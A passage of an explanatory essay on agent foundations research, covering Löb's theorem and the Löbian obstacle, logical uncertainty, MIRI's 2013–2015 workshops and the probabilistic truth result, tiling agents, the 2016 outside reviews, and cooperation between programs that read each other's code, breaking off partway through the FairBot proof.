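# How key results in agent foundations were discovered, and which steps current AI could have performed

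## What agent foundations studies, and what kinds of step make up a discovery

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised reasoning and decision-making by agents that are part of the world they reason about. An agent is anything that forms beliefs and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, though the field mainly studies artificial ones. Much of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They argued that nobody can justify confidence in a very capable AI system without a formal account of the problem it is meant to solve, and that no such account existed for general intelligence.

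The field's best-known results are a probabilistic treatment of truth, cooperation between programs using Löb's theorem, reflective oracles, logical induction, infra-Bayesianism and the power-seeking theorems. Finding them took several different kinds of work, and an AI system might be good at one kind and poor at another. To judge which parts a current system could have done, readers need some of the mathematics and names for the kinds of work.

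### An agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the subject through two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons, and can hold in his head the whole game and every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change, and has almost none of Alexei's advantages.

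Standard theory describes Alexei well. The most complete statement of that theory is AIXI, a mathematical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives shorter programs more weight, discards the programs that its observations contradict, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it is larger than any environment it considers. Emmy is smaller than her environment and cannot store even one complete hypothesis about it. This undermines realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. Many guarantees in learning theory rest on that assumption.

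Emmy must also reason about her own reasoning. If she plans to improve herself or build a successor, she has to judge whether a reasoner like her, or better than her, will reach sound conclusions.

A world bigger than Emmy can also contain copies of her. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When a deterministic program plays against its exact copy, standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed, because neither machine can physically affect the other, and recommends defection. Soares and Fallenstein object that the two moves cannot differ, so this reasoning considers outcomes that are logically impossible. Letting the copy's move change too would require a rule for what counts as a copy, and they point out that nobody has a satisfactory one. The opponent might run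 the same algorithm in another programming language, or do the same thing only 98% of the time.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, a theory of the counting numbers. Proofs are finite strings of symbols, which can be coded as numbers, so arithmetic can express statements about what it proves. Kurt Gödel used this in 1931 to prove his second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent theory containing a certain amount of elementary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that the result concerns provability in that same theory. A stronger theory may well prove the weaker one consistent.

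Write □P for the arithmetical statement "the theory proves P". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if the theory proves □P → P, then it proves P. This means a theory can prove the seemingly harmless claim "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it already proves P. Löb was answering a question the logician Leon Henkin had posed in 1952, about whether a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability is provable. For such a sentence □H → H holds trivially, so by Löb's theorem H is provable. *The Henkin Sentence*, by Halbach and Visser, traces the history of Henkin's question.

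The Open Logic Project, a free textbook on logic, introduces the proof with a joke argument that Santa Claus exists. Let X be the sentence "If X is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose X is true. Then the conditional holds, and its first half holds by supposition, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if X is true then Santa Claus exists, which is X itself. So X is true and Santa Claus exists. The argument fails in arithmetic because arithmetic cannot define "true" for its own sentences. It can define "provable", and replacing "true" with "provable" makes the argument sound. Suppose that the theory proves □P → P.

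1. Gödel's method of self-reference supplies a sentence L for which the theory proves that L is equivalent to □L → P.
2. A proof of L would yield a proof of □L → P. It would also yield a proof of □L, since the theory can check any given proof. Together these would yield a proof of P. The theory can follow this reasoning, so it proves □L → □P.
3. From the supposition and step 2, it proves □L → P.
4. That statement is equivalent to L, so it proves L.
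5. Having a proof of L, it proves □L, and by step 3 it proves P.

Gödel's second theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If P is "0 = 1", consistency means that □P is false, which is logically equivalent to □P → P. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency therefore proves that 0 = 1.

Löb's theorem can also lead an agent to choose wrongly in a very simple decision. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either five dollars or ten and knows its own source code. It searches for proofs about what it would get from each choice, takes the five if it finds a proof that the five brings more, and otherwise takes the ten. Let P be "if the agent takes five it gets five, and if it takes ten it gets nothing". If P were provable, the agent would find the proof and take the five. Both halves of P would then be true, the first because the agent takes five and gets five,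 and the second because logic counts a conditional as true when its "if" part is false. So □P → P is provable, and by Löb's theorem so is P. If the agent searches long enough, it finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

### The Löbian obstacle

Löb's theorem also limits how far one reasoner can trust another. LaVictoire (2015), in *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, imagines a program, Deep Thought 1.0, that takes an action only after proving that the action has good consequences. It considers building Deep Thought 2.0, which has the same goals and greater deductive power. It cannot work out in advance what the successor will do, so it must argue in general that the successor acts only on what it proves, that whatever it proves is true, and that its actions will therefore be good. The second premise is □P → P for every sentence P of the form "this action is good", where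 □ now means provability in the successor's theory. If the original could prove this premise, it could also prove that its own proofs of such sentences are sound, since the successor can prove everything the original can. By Löb's theorem it would then prove every action good, including the disastrous ones. The Löbian obstacle is that a proof-based agent cannot prove its own reasoning sound, and so cannot fully trust a successor that reasons as it does.

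People agree that the theorem is true but disagree about how much it matters. In the online discussion of LaVictoire's notes, one reader proposed that the agent act whenever it can prove an action good on the assumption that its own reasoning is consistent. LaVictoire replied that a theory which assumes its own consistency is inconsistent. Another reader thought the proposal avoided this inconsistency if it was treated as a rule for action rather than a new axiom, but that it still gave no way to trust a successor with stronger proofs. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues instead that any agent that acts on its proofs already believes, outside the formal system, that the system is sound, and that it can extend this belief to proofs from other agents. This solves the problem partly by changing it, since the agent no longer acts only on what it has proved.

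It is also unclear whether real AI systems will resemble theorem-provers. When the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had MIRI's papers reviewed in 2016, one of its advisers doubted that the obstacle would affect probabilistic reasoners who judge their own reliability by the kinds of evidence humans use. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed with most of this, but defended the work on the grounds that the best available models of abstract reasoning cannot handle self-reference, and that the obstacle is a symptom that might lead researchers to the cause. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski has since extended the trust problem to agents that maximise expected utility.

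### Logical uncertainty

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements whose truth is fixed by logic but has not yet been computed or proved. For example, nobody has computed the digit of π in decimal place 10^100, so a sensible person would put the probability that it is a 7 at about one in ten, even though the definition of π already determines the digit. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because its rules assign probability 1 to whatever follows from things one is certain of, and 0 to whatever contradicts them. Under those rules, an ideal reasoner who knows what π is must assign the claim a probability of 0 or 1.

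Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the point with a box that contains a complex machine. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Probability theory can represent uncertainty about which machine is in the box, but not the uncertainty of someone who has the full blueprint and still doesn't know which chute the ball will come out of. Most people are in this position with most computer programs.

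A reasoner's beliefs still have to respect logic to some extent. The probabilities it gives the ten possible values of an unknown digit of π should add up to 1, for instance, and if it has seen many digits without finding a pattern, it should be as confident of a 3 as of a 5. But Demski and Garrabrant note that, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities can be fully consistent with a sufficiently rich theory. Starting from an inconsistent assignment and updating on each new proof does not work either, since the beliefs can swing back and forth forever. In 2014 the problem was more basic than finding an algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that it was not yet clear which properties one should want the probabilities to have, or which were possible.

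### Fixed points

A fixed point of a map is a point that the map sends to itself. If f is a continuous function from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself, the difference f(x) − x is at least zero when x = 0 and at most zero when x = 1. Because the difference is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere in the interval, and f(x) = x there. The cosine function, for example, has a fixed point near 0.739. L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that every continuous map from a solid ball to itself, in any finite number of dimensions, has at least one fixed point. There may be many, and the theorem gives no quick way to find one.

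Fixed points matter wherever a description affects the thing it describes. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p that a mayor will win re-election, and voters react, so that the real probability becomes f(p). If f is continuous, some announcement is accurate, so f(p) = p. But if the mayor is certain to win when p is below one half and certain to lose otherwise, f jumps at one half and every announcement is wrong. Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 theorem covers many such cases by letting the map send a point to a set of values, provided that the sets are convex (without gaps or dents) and vary without sudden breaks. If announcing exactly one half can lead to any probability of winning, then one half is a fixed point, which removes the paradox but requires the outcome there to be random.

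### Seven kinds of step

A step, in what follows, is one identifiable move in a discovery. The table gives each kind an example from mathematics outside the field.

| Kind of step | What the researcher does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem choice | Picks one question out of the many open ones | Henkin asks in 1952 about the sentence equivalent to its own provability |
| Criterion | States a precise condition that a solution must meet, before knowing any solution | David Hilbert, in the 1920s, demands a proof by elementary, finite methods that mathematics is consistent |
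| Definition | Fixes the exact meaning of a notion on which later work will rest | Alan Turing, in 1936, defines a computable number as one whose digits a certain simple machine can print |
| Reframing | Restates a problem in different terms so that other mathematics applies to it | John Nash, in 1950, restates equilibrium in a game as a fixed point of the map from strategies to best replies, so that Kakutani's theorem applies |
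| Construction | Offers an explicit object or algorithm as meeting a criterion | Joseph Liouville writes down a decimal, with 1s in places 1, 2, 6, 24 and so on and 0s elsewhere, that solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients |
| Proof | Derives a stated claim from accepted premises | Andrew Wiles, in the 1990s, proves the theorem that Fermat had stated in the 1630s |
| Giving up an approach | Drops a line of attack, or a requirement behind it | William Rowan Hamilton, in 1843, stops trying to multiply triples of numbers, turns to quadruples, and lets go of the rule that ab = ba |

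These kinds of step overlap. Turing's machine is both a construction and the central part of a definition, and Hamilton's decision to give up on triples was half of a discovery. A criterion can also be good even if nobody can meet it. On the usual reading, Gödel's second theorem showed that Hilbert's demand could not be met in its original form, and Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel's theorems*, counts this among the theorem's best-known applications in philosophy.

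### What the record of a discovery adds

A finished paper presents definitions, then theorems, then proofs. It seldom mentions the definitions that failed or the months spent on the wrong question, so a reader can check the proof without learning which step was hard. First Proof, a 2026 test of AI systems on unpublished research problems, relies on the distinction between proving a stated claim and posing the question. Soares says that choosing which lead to pursue is a matter of mathematical intuition, and reports that MIRI found it very difficult to explain its choices to Open Philanthropy's staff.

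Good solutions also tend to look easy afterwards. In remarks that Soares appended to his comments, the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that the most useful ideas would have simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem would respond, "Oh I could have thought of that." Soares and Fallenstein give the example of Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position before it. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. Programming students now find the tree obvious, but Poe did not see it, though he was intelligent and had thought hard about the question.

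One weakness of records of discovery is that they often rely on memory. The day after Hamilton found his quadruples, he wrote to a friend and set out the mathematics that had led him to them. But the famous story of him carving the formula into a Dublin bridge comes from letters he wrote at least fifteen years later. For many discoveries, only such later accounts exist.

Hindsight distorts accounts of a discovery more subtly. Someone who knows which path worked tends to remember the steps that led to the result and forget the others, or to describe a lucky guess as a plan. The best protection is a dated document written before the outcome was known. For example, before the 2016 reviews, Soares wrote down how he expected them to go, and gave a 60% chance that outside reviewers would find one paper on logical uncertainty middling.

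The hardest weakness to correct in these records is that they mostly cover successes. Researchers rarely publish accounts of reframings that led nowhere, or of the many criteria they tried before finding one that worked. A reader can therefore learn that a step helped lead to a theorem without learning whether the person who took it had good judgement or had simply tried many things.

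## The MIRI research workshops of 2013–2015 and probabilistic truth

Several of the field's results began at short workshops that MIRI held between November 2012 and 2015. Before then, MIRI had mostly done public outreach. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, explains the change. In November 2012, four researchers met for a week as an experiment and found the core of the paper *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. MIRI then planned a series of such meetings, hoping to find people to hire, interest outsiders in its open problems, and make progress on those problems.

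### The workshops

The four at the first meeting were Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, who both worked at Google. In April 2013 MIRI brought together as many people and open problems as it could, to learn which problems were tractable and who was likely to contribute. Twelve people came. MIRI had announced that only the original four would continue after the first nine days, but five people stayed for the full three weeks. Later meetings were shorter and covered fewer topics. The dates and sizes below come from *Research Workshops*, a list on MIRI's website, and from Muehlhauser's review.

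| Meeting | People | Topic | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–18 November 2012, Berkeley | 4 | The Löbian obstacle | Core of the truth result |
| 3–24 April 2013, Berkeley | 12 (5 throughout) | Many open problems at once | Progress on probabilistic truth, on cooperation between programs, and on trust in successors |
| 8–14 July 2013, Berkeley | 8 | Logical uncertainty, the Löbian obstacle | A negative result on learning mathematical statements |
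| 7–13 September 2013, Berkeley | 11 | Decision theory | New toy problems, a partial formalisation of one decision theory |
| 23–29 November 2013, Oxford | 11 | Logical uncertainty, self-reflective agents | Partial results, taken further in December |
| 14–20 December 2013, Berkeley | 13 | The same as in November | Seven technical reports |
| 3–11 May 2014, Berkeley | 9, all veterans | Various open problems | At least one technical report |
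| May–August 2015, Berkeley (six meetings of three days) | 9 to 11 each | Decision theory, logical uncertainty, reasoning about smarter successors | Short posts online |

The 2015 meetings were introductions for newcomers, who worked through open problems and began their own projects. That July, the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that MIRI had helped start, ran the first MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a three-week course for prospective researchers.

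The workshops seldom developed a result from start to finish. Patrick LaVictoire was already working on cooperation between programs when he arrived in April 2013, and the group improved his work. Yudkowsky brought a draft paper on trust between an agent and its successors to the same meeting, rewrote much of it based on what happened there, and published it in June. The paper took about two months of researchers' time. The December reports were brief by comparison. MIRI noted that several of them built on the July and November workshops and on research that Christiano, Benya Fallenstein and others had done between meetings.

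Some of the work seems to have led to no lasting result. After the first workshop, MIRI announced that the new framework also yielded a probabilistic set theory with unrestricted comprehension, the rule that every property defines a set, which leads to contradiction in ordinary logic. A few months later Yudkowsky warned that this part could easily fail, and Muehlhauser left it out of his review of the year. MIRI's list of workshops, which runs to 2018, describes the decision theory results of September 2013 as "still being written up". The list has the same note beside the July result, though Abram Demski described that result in a blog post, so the note may only mean that nobody updated the page.

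Some mathematical statements assert that every number passes a certain test, as Goldbach's conjecture does for even numbers. Others assert that for every number there is a larger one that passes, as the twin prime conjecture does. The July result exposed a risk in an appealing criterion, that a reasoner should grow certain of each true statement of the first kind as it checks more cases. The participants proved that a probability distribution built to do this can give probability zero to true statements of the second kind.

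Thirty-five researchers attended the 2013 workshops. Fifteen had doctorates, three held university faculty posts, and nearly all were under 30. Muehlhauser wanted more experienced participants, partly because they would know more of the related work. This had been a problem in July, when, as Fallenstein later admitted, the group stumbled because it did not know the logician Haim Gaifman's work on logical uncertainty well enough. Muehlhauser still judged that MIRI had published about as much research of this kind in 2013 as in the previous twelve years combined. But he was assessing his own organisation, and he added that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in those twelve years, most of it unpublished, than MIRI and its workshops made in 2013.

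### Replacing truth with probability

An agent that wants to argue "my decisions are good because my beliefs are true" has to talk about truth in the same language in which it holds its beliefs. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no consistent theory containing arithmetic can have a predicate True and prove, for every sentence φ in its language, that True('φ') is equivalent to φ, where 'φ' is the number that codes φ. Gödel's method of self-reference constructs a liar sentence, which is provably equivalent to the claim that True does not hold of that sentence. A theory with such a predicate would therefore prove that the liar sentence is equivalent to its own negation, which is a contradiction.

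Logicians had two standard ways around this. One was to discuss the truth of a language's sentences only in a richer language, but then an agent can never discuss the truth of everything it believes. The other was to leave some sentences neither true nor false, but then many ordinary sentences lose their truth value along with the paradoxical ones. Christiano and his co-authors reframed the problem in terms of probability instead of truth, keeping a single language and giving every sentence a probability. They chose the problem because of MIRI's interest in AI systems that modify themselves, since the November workshop aimed to overcome the Löbian obstacle.

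Next they needed to define which assignments of probabilities are sensible. A model of a theory is a mathematical structure in which all the theory's axioms hold and every sentence is either true or false. An assignment P is coherent if a total weight of 1 can be distributed over models so that, for every sentence φ, P(φ) is the weight of the models in which φ is true. It follows that contradictions get probability 0, tautologies get 1, and P(φ) equals P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

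Conversely, any P that obeys these rules is coherent. To prove this, one can go through all sentences in order and, whenever the earlier choices don't settle a sentence, add either it or its negation at random, using P's probabilities conditional on those choices. This produces a complete, consistent theory that contains φ with probability P(φ). Readers of the early draft noticed that its rules did not force "φ and ψ" to have the same probability as "ψ and φ". Requiring logically equivalent sentences to have equal probabilities fixes this.

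The authors then added a symbol, written Prob here, with which sentences can mention their own probabilities. Nothing yet connects this symbol to P. A coherent P could give φ probability 1 and also give probability 1 to the statement that Prob('φ') is zero. The criterion that rules this out is the reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Prob('φ') < b) = 1.

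In words, if P(φ) lies strictly between two fractions a and b, then P assigns probability 1 to the statement that Prob('φ') lies strictly between them. The converse holds in a slightly weaker form. If P assigns positive probability to the statement that Prob('φ') lies between a and b, endpoints included, then P(φ) lies in that range, because otherwise P would assign that statement probability 0.

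### The liar sentence and the margin of error

The principle lets P estimate each of its own values to any precision, but never requires certainty about an exact value. This matters for a sentence G equivalent to Prob('G') < 1, which in effect means "my probability is less than 1".

Suppose P assigned probability 1 to every true statement about its own exact values. If P(G) were 1, P would assign probability 1 to the statement that Prob('G') is 1, and therefore to the negation of G, so P(G) would be 0. If P(G) were less than 1, P would assign probability 1 to the statement that Prob('G') is less than 1, and therefore to G, so P(G) would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so no such P exists.

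The second case still fails under the reflection principle. If P(G) were 0.9, for example, P would assign probability 1 to Prob('G') being below 0.95, and hence to G. So P(G) must be 1. P then assigns probability 1 to Prob('G') being above any given fraction below 1, but the principle does not require it to assign probability 1 to Prob('G') being equal to 1, so the contradiction disappears. However, since P assigns probability 1 to G, it also assigns probability 1 to Prob('G') being below 1, by less than any positive fraction. P is therefore wrong about its own value by an infinitesimal amount.

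A related sentence, H, is "my probability is less than one half". If P(H) were below one half, P would assign H probability 1, and if P(H) were above one half, P would assign H probability 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(H) must be exactly one half. This is the same problem as the forecaster and the mayor, and it has the same solution, which is to leave the outcome open when the probability is exactly one half.

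### The proof by Kakutani's theorem

The proof that some P satisfies the principle relies on the second reframing, which was to treat P's accuracy about itself as a fixed point.

1. Let A be the set of all coherent assignments that give probability 1 to the theory's axioms. Each is a point with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for every sentence. A is not empty, because the truth values in any single model form such an assignment. It is convex, because the average of two coherent assignments is coherent. It is also compact, which here means that every sequence in A has a subsequence converging to a member of A.
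2. For each P in A, list every true statement that P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, and write it using the symbol Prob. Let f(P) be the set of all Q in A that are certain of everything on this list. Such a Q is accurate about P. There is always at least one, because one can take a model of the axioms and interpret Prob as P, and f(P) is convex.
3. The sets f(P) vary without sudden breaks. Suppose that P₁, P₂ and so on approach P, that Q₁, Q₂ and so on approach Q, and that each Qₙ is accurate about Pₙ. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pₙ(φ) from some point on. From there on Qₙ is certain of the statement, so Q is too. Hence Q is accurate about P.
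4. Kakutani's theorem, in its version for infinitely many dimensions, now gives a P that belongs to f(P). This P is accurate about itself, as the reflection principle demands.

Step 3 would fail if the list in step 2 contained exact values. The numbers 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on approach one half but never equal it, so a statement can be true of the limit without being true of any number in the sequence. The margin of error that keeps the liar sentence from causing a contradiction therefore also allows Kakutani's theorem to apply.

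The result has a proof but no construction. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a suitable P exists and gives no way to compute one.

By Yudkowsky's account of the week, Christiano arrived with the idea of using a fixed-point theorem to get consistent self-reference for probabilities. The group then showed that one version after another either could not work or would not help a self-modifying AI, and did not reach a version that looked viable until a day after the workshop was due to end. So one person supplied the central reframing at the start, and the group spent most of its effort ruling out approaches. Yudkowsky wrote this some months later, knowing that the idea had worked, and he did not list the versions that failed. Nobody outside the group can tell whether the margin of error came from thinking about the liar paradox or from finding out what the fixed-point theorem needed.

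MIRI released a draft on 22 March 2013. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, which is a fair description. The theorem still holds, since P is not a truth predicate and is not exactly right about itself.

### Trusting a successor

The November group had set out to overcome the Löbian obstacle, but the truth result did not remove it. MIRI later wrote that a similar approach might get around Löb's theorem but that nobody had explored this yet. More than a year later, qmaurmann (2014) had tried to prove a probabilistic version of the theorem and, in *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic*, was still working out how the theorem carries over to the new logic. Most of the workshops' progress on trust used ordinary logic.

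Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the goal in their June 2013 paper on "tiling agents". An agent tiles if it can approve a successor that works by the same standards, which can approve another, and so on without limit, like tiles covering a floor. The simplest attempt to meet this criterion uses a stack of theories, each of which proves the theory below it sound. An agent using the tenth theory can build a successor that uses the ninth, but the attempt fails because the theories eventually run out.

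One of Fallenstein's December reports constructed an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next one consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does not rule out such a sequence. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had found a related method, the "infinite waterfall", before 2010. An agent that moves down such a sequence can always build a successor, but the successor's theory can never prove everything its predecessor's could.

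Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, which the April group improved, lets every generation use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and an axiom stating that if κ is greater than zero, whatever the theory proves is true when κ − 1 replaces κ. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the sentence the theory can infer from a proof is never quite the sentence proved. Because κ is unspecified, the successor's theory is formally no weaker than the original's. Some of the difficulty remained, and another of Fallenstein's December reports is titled *Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism*.

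Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox, also among the seven reports, showed that an agent can trust its successors too much. Imagine an agent whose only goal is that someone press a button at some point. Each day it may press the button or leave the job to its successor, which has the same goal and reasons in the same way. If the agent can prove that its successor will get the button pressed, it has no need to press the button today. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, and each agent has proved something false. A theory that lets agents trust their successors completely over an unlimited future is therefore unsound, and any solution to the Löbian obstacle has to allow some trust, but less than this. Fallenstein's 2014 working paper *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic* found a version of the paradox in Christiano's system too.

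The remaining reports dealt with narrower questions, including how the five-and-ten problem arises for tiling agents and whether theories defined in terms of themselves are well defined. The mathematician Nik Weaver attended the first day of the December workshop and presented a paper replying critically to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, with a different account of how a formal system might verify its own soundness.

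Fallenstein also left a rare record of an abandoned approach. Fallenstein was so surprised that Christiano's system existed that, briefly in April, Fallenstein hoped to find a more general way around undecidability, the fact that no procedure can settle every question about what programs do. Christiano quickly explained why the hope was unfounded.

### The charge that MIRI oversold the result

In late 2013 Muehlhauser's *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* used the truth result as an example of a discovery that could have come decades earlier. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford researcher who had been at the April workshop, replied in the comments that the result was interesting but that MIRI had oversold it, at least as a contribution to AI. He argued that people predict their own future behaviour well enough despite Löb's theorem, and said he had seen no argument that AI systems would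 be different. He added that programmers routinely prove facts about programs, although no method works for all programs.

Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the significance of his result, and called his own work "plausibly but not obviously a significant contribution". He still defended the question. He argued that no known formal framework captured the idea that one's decisions are good because one's beliefs match reality, and that humans' ability to reason this way shows only that there is something to understand.

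In the longest exchange, Steinhardt sketched a way for an AI to check a proposed change to itself. The AI would divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, work out which groups could lead to which, and check the resulting finite system, which a computer can always do. It would restrict itself to changes that are easy to check in this way. Fallenstein answered that no designer can check the millionth successor in detail, because a far more capable system will have built it on principles the designer doesn't understand. The first system can't check its own distant successors in detail either, so it needs the general argument that Löb's theorem blocks.

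They eventually found where they differed. Fallenstein guessed, and Steinhardt confirmed, that Steinhardt expected there to be some form of reasoning, closer to human reasoning than to formal proof, that escapes Löb's theorem and is still safe enough for an AI that rewrites itself. Fallenstein thought this unlikely, and doubted that anyone would find such reasoning by accident. They agreed on the mathematics, and the objection was to the choice of problem, so no further theorem about Löb's sentence could have settled the matter.

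### The outside reviews of 2016

Open Philanthropy put similar questions to a larger group when it considered a grant to MIRI in 2016. MIRI submitted five recent results that it thought noteworthy. Four technical advisers, including Christiano and Steinhardt, reviewed the papers, along with seven computer science professors and one graduate student. The truth result was not among the five. Open Philanthropy had asked for work from the previous 18 months, mainly by newer staff, partly because Christiano might have co-authored older papers.

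The reviewed paper closest to the early workshops was by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a Cambridge researcher who had attended the Oxford meeting. They implemented parametric polymorphism in HOL, a logic that mathematicians and engineers use for computer-checked proofs. Their version of κ is the number of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that the usual axioms cannot prove they exist. Anything the embedded copy of the logic proves assuming n such cardinals is true if n + 1 of them exist, so each further level of trust requires one more cardinal.

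This paper got the best reception in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The external reviewer thought that about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately and finish the programming in well under a year, though the conceptual decisions were harder to predict. The reviewer also pointed out that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program. One adviser called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than most safety research because future AI systems would probably not reason by proving theorems.

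The other two published sets of reviews concerned logical uncertainty and were less favorable. One external reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* said the theorems appeared correct but saw no reason to think the paper required the right properties, an objection to the criterion rather than the proofs. A reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* found errors in the main proof, though they were probably fixable. One reviewer estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce that paper's results, while the other estimated that a competent graduate student would need a day or two. Both were estimating the time needed once someone had posed the question, and both said that the setting or the specific results were new.

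Open Philanthropy concluded that the work it had reviewed was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers largely agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the approach behind today's systems. Open Philanthropy considered this second judgement tentative for two reasons. Few people were qualified to assess the work, and the most optimistic adviser, Christiano, was also the one who had thought about these topics the longest. It also had no external review of the fifth result, on logical induction, which MIRI had asked it to keep confidential.

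Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year and instead gave $500,000 for one year. MIRI (2016) announced the grant in September as its largest to date. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) describes the funder's earlier reservations and recommends $3.75 million over three years.

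## Cooperation between programs that can read each other's code

Patrick LaVictoire's problem at the April 2013 workshop was a version of the prisoner's dilemma that economists had studied since the 1980s. Two people each write a program to play the game once. Each program receives the other's source code as input, then cooperates or defects. Either person can safely submit DefectBot, a program that always defects, but two DefectBots both do badly. The problem is to write a program that can reach mutual cooperation but never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

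### Programs that recognise their own copies

The idea began in the 1960s, when the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued that two rational people who know each other to be rational should both cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later named this reasoning superrationality, but many decision theorists doubt that similar minds must choose alike. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces how economists made the question mathematical. In 1987 Ken Binmore modelled the players as Turing machines that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before play, although he rejected cooperation as irrational.

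Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. The 2014 paper calls it CliqueBot. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz placed it in a general theory. He defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither author could do better by submitting a different one. Two CliqueBots form such a pair, because if either author submits a different program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and that author does worse than under mutual cooperation whatever the new program does.

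CliqueBot's cooperation is brittle because two programs that use the same strategy but different variable names defect against each other. Giving the program a list of acceptable opponents helps a little, but then the programmer has to do all the reasoning in advance. Another natural idea is to run the opponent's program and see what it does, but if both programs do this, neither ever finishes, because each simulates the other simulating it.

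### Slepnev's puzzle

Yudkowsky had proposed the informal strategy of cooperating exactly when the two players' moves match. This rule has no consistent answer against DefectBot. If the program cooperates, the moves differ, so it should defect, but if it defects, the moves match, so it should cooperate.

In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, who posted as cousin_it on LessWrong, a forum that MIRI then ran, replaced "match" with "provably match". His post *AI cooperation in practice* describes a program that checks every proof up to some enormous length. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its move equals its opponent's, and otherwise it defects. Against DefectBot it finds no proof and defects, without contradiction. Slepnev asked what two such programs would do against each other, possibly with different proof systems and length limits. He thought he could use Löb's theorem to prove that they cooperate,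 but he had studied the logic for only four days and warned that the proof was probably wrong or incomplete. Readers checked it, and several of their objections confused what is true with what a program can prove, a distinction the strategy depends on.

By May 2012 Slepnev was drafting a paper, which he posted in *Loebian cooperation version 2* (2012). He wanted to state precisely that this kind of cooperation survives small changes to the code, but found that one obvious definition of a small change did not distinguish his method from exact matching. He settled on two conditions. First, a program must never cooperate with one that defects against it. Second, there must be a short proof that the program cooperates whenever a proof of limited length shows that its move matches its opponent's. Any two programs that meet both conditions cooperate, even if their code differs.

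The argument relied on a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Slepnev had stated but not yet proved. A reader pointed out that some proof systems might need far longer proofs than Slepnev had assumed, and Slepnev agreed to add an assumption.

Slepnev was not on MIRI's staff. MIRI credits much of the progress in this area to a mailing list that grew out of its March 2010 decision theory workshop, and mostly to outsiders on that list, including Slepnev, Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov.

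### Why two FairBots cooperate

The April 2013 group worked with a simpler program, FairBot, which cooperates with an opponent if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. LaVictoire's June 2013 post *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which announced the paper's first version, credited FairBot to Slepnev's 2010 post. The paper credits the proof below to an unpublished draft by Slepnev.

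No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By FairBot's definition, Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, so it also proves P by Löb's theorem.

This proof relies on the two players being identical, so Bárász and colleagues give a longer one for two separately written FairBots. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

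1. By the two definitions, arithmetic proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. It therefore proves that if □A and □B both hold, then A and B both hold.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part. So arithmetic proves that □(A and B) implies "A and B".
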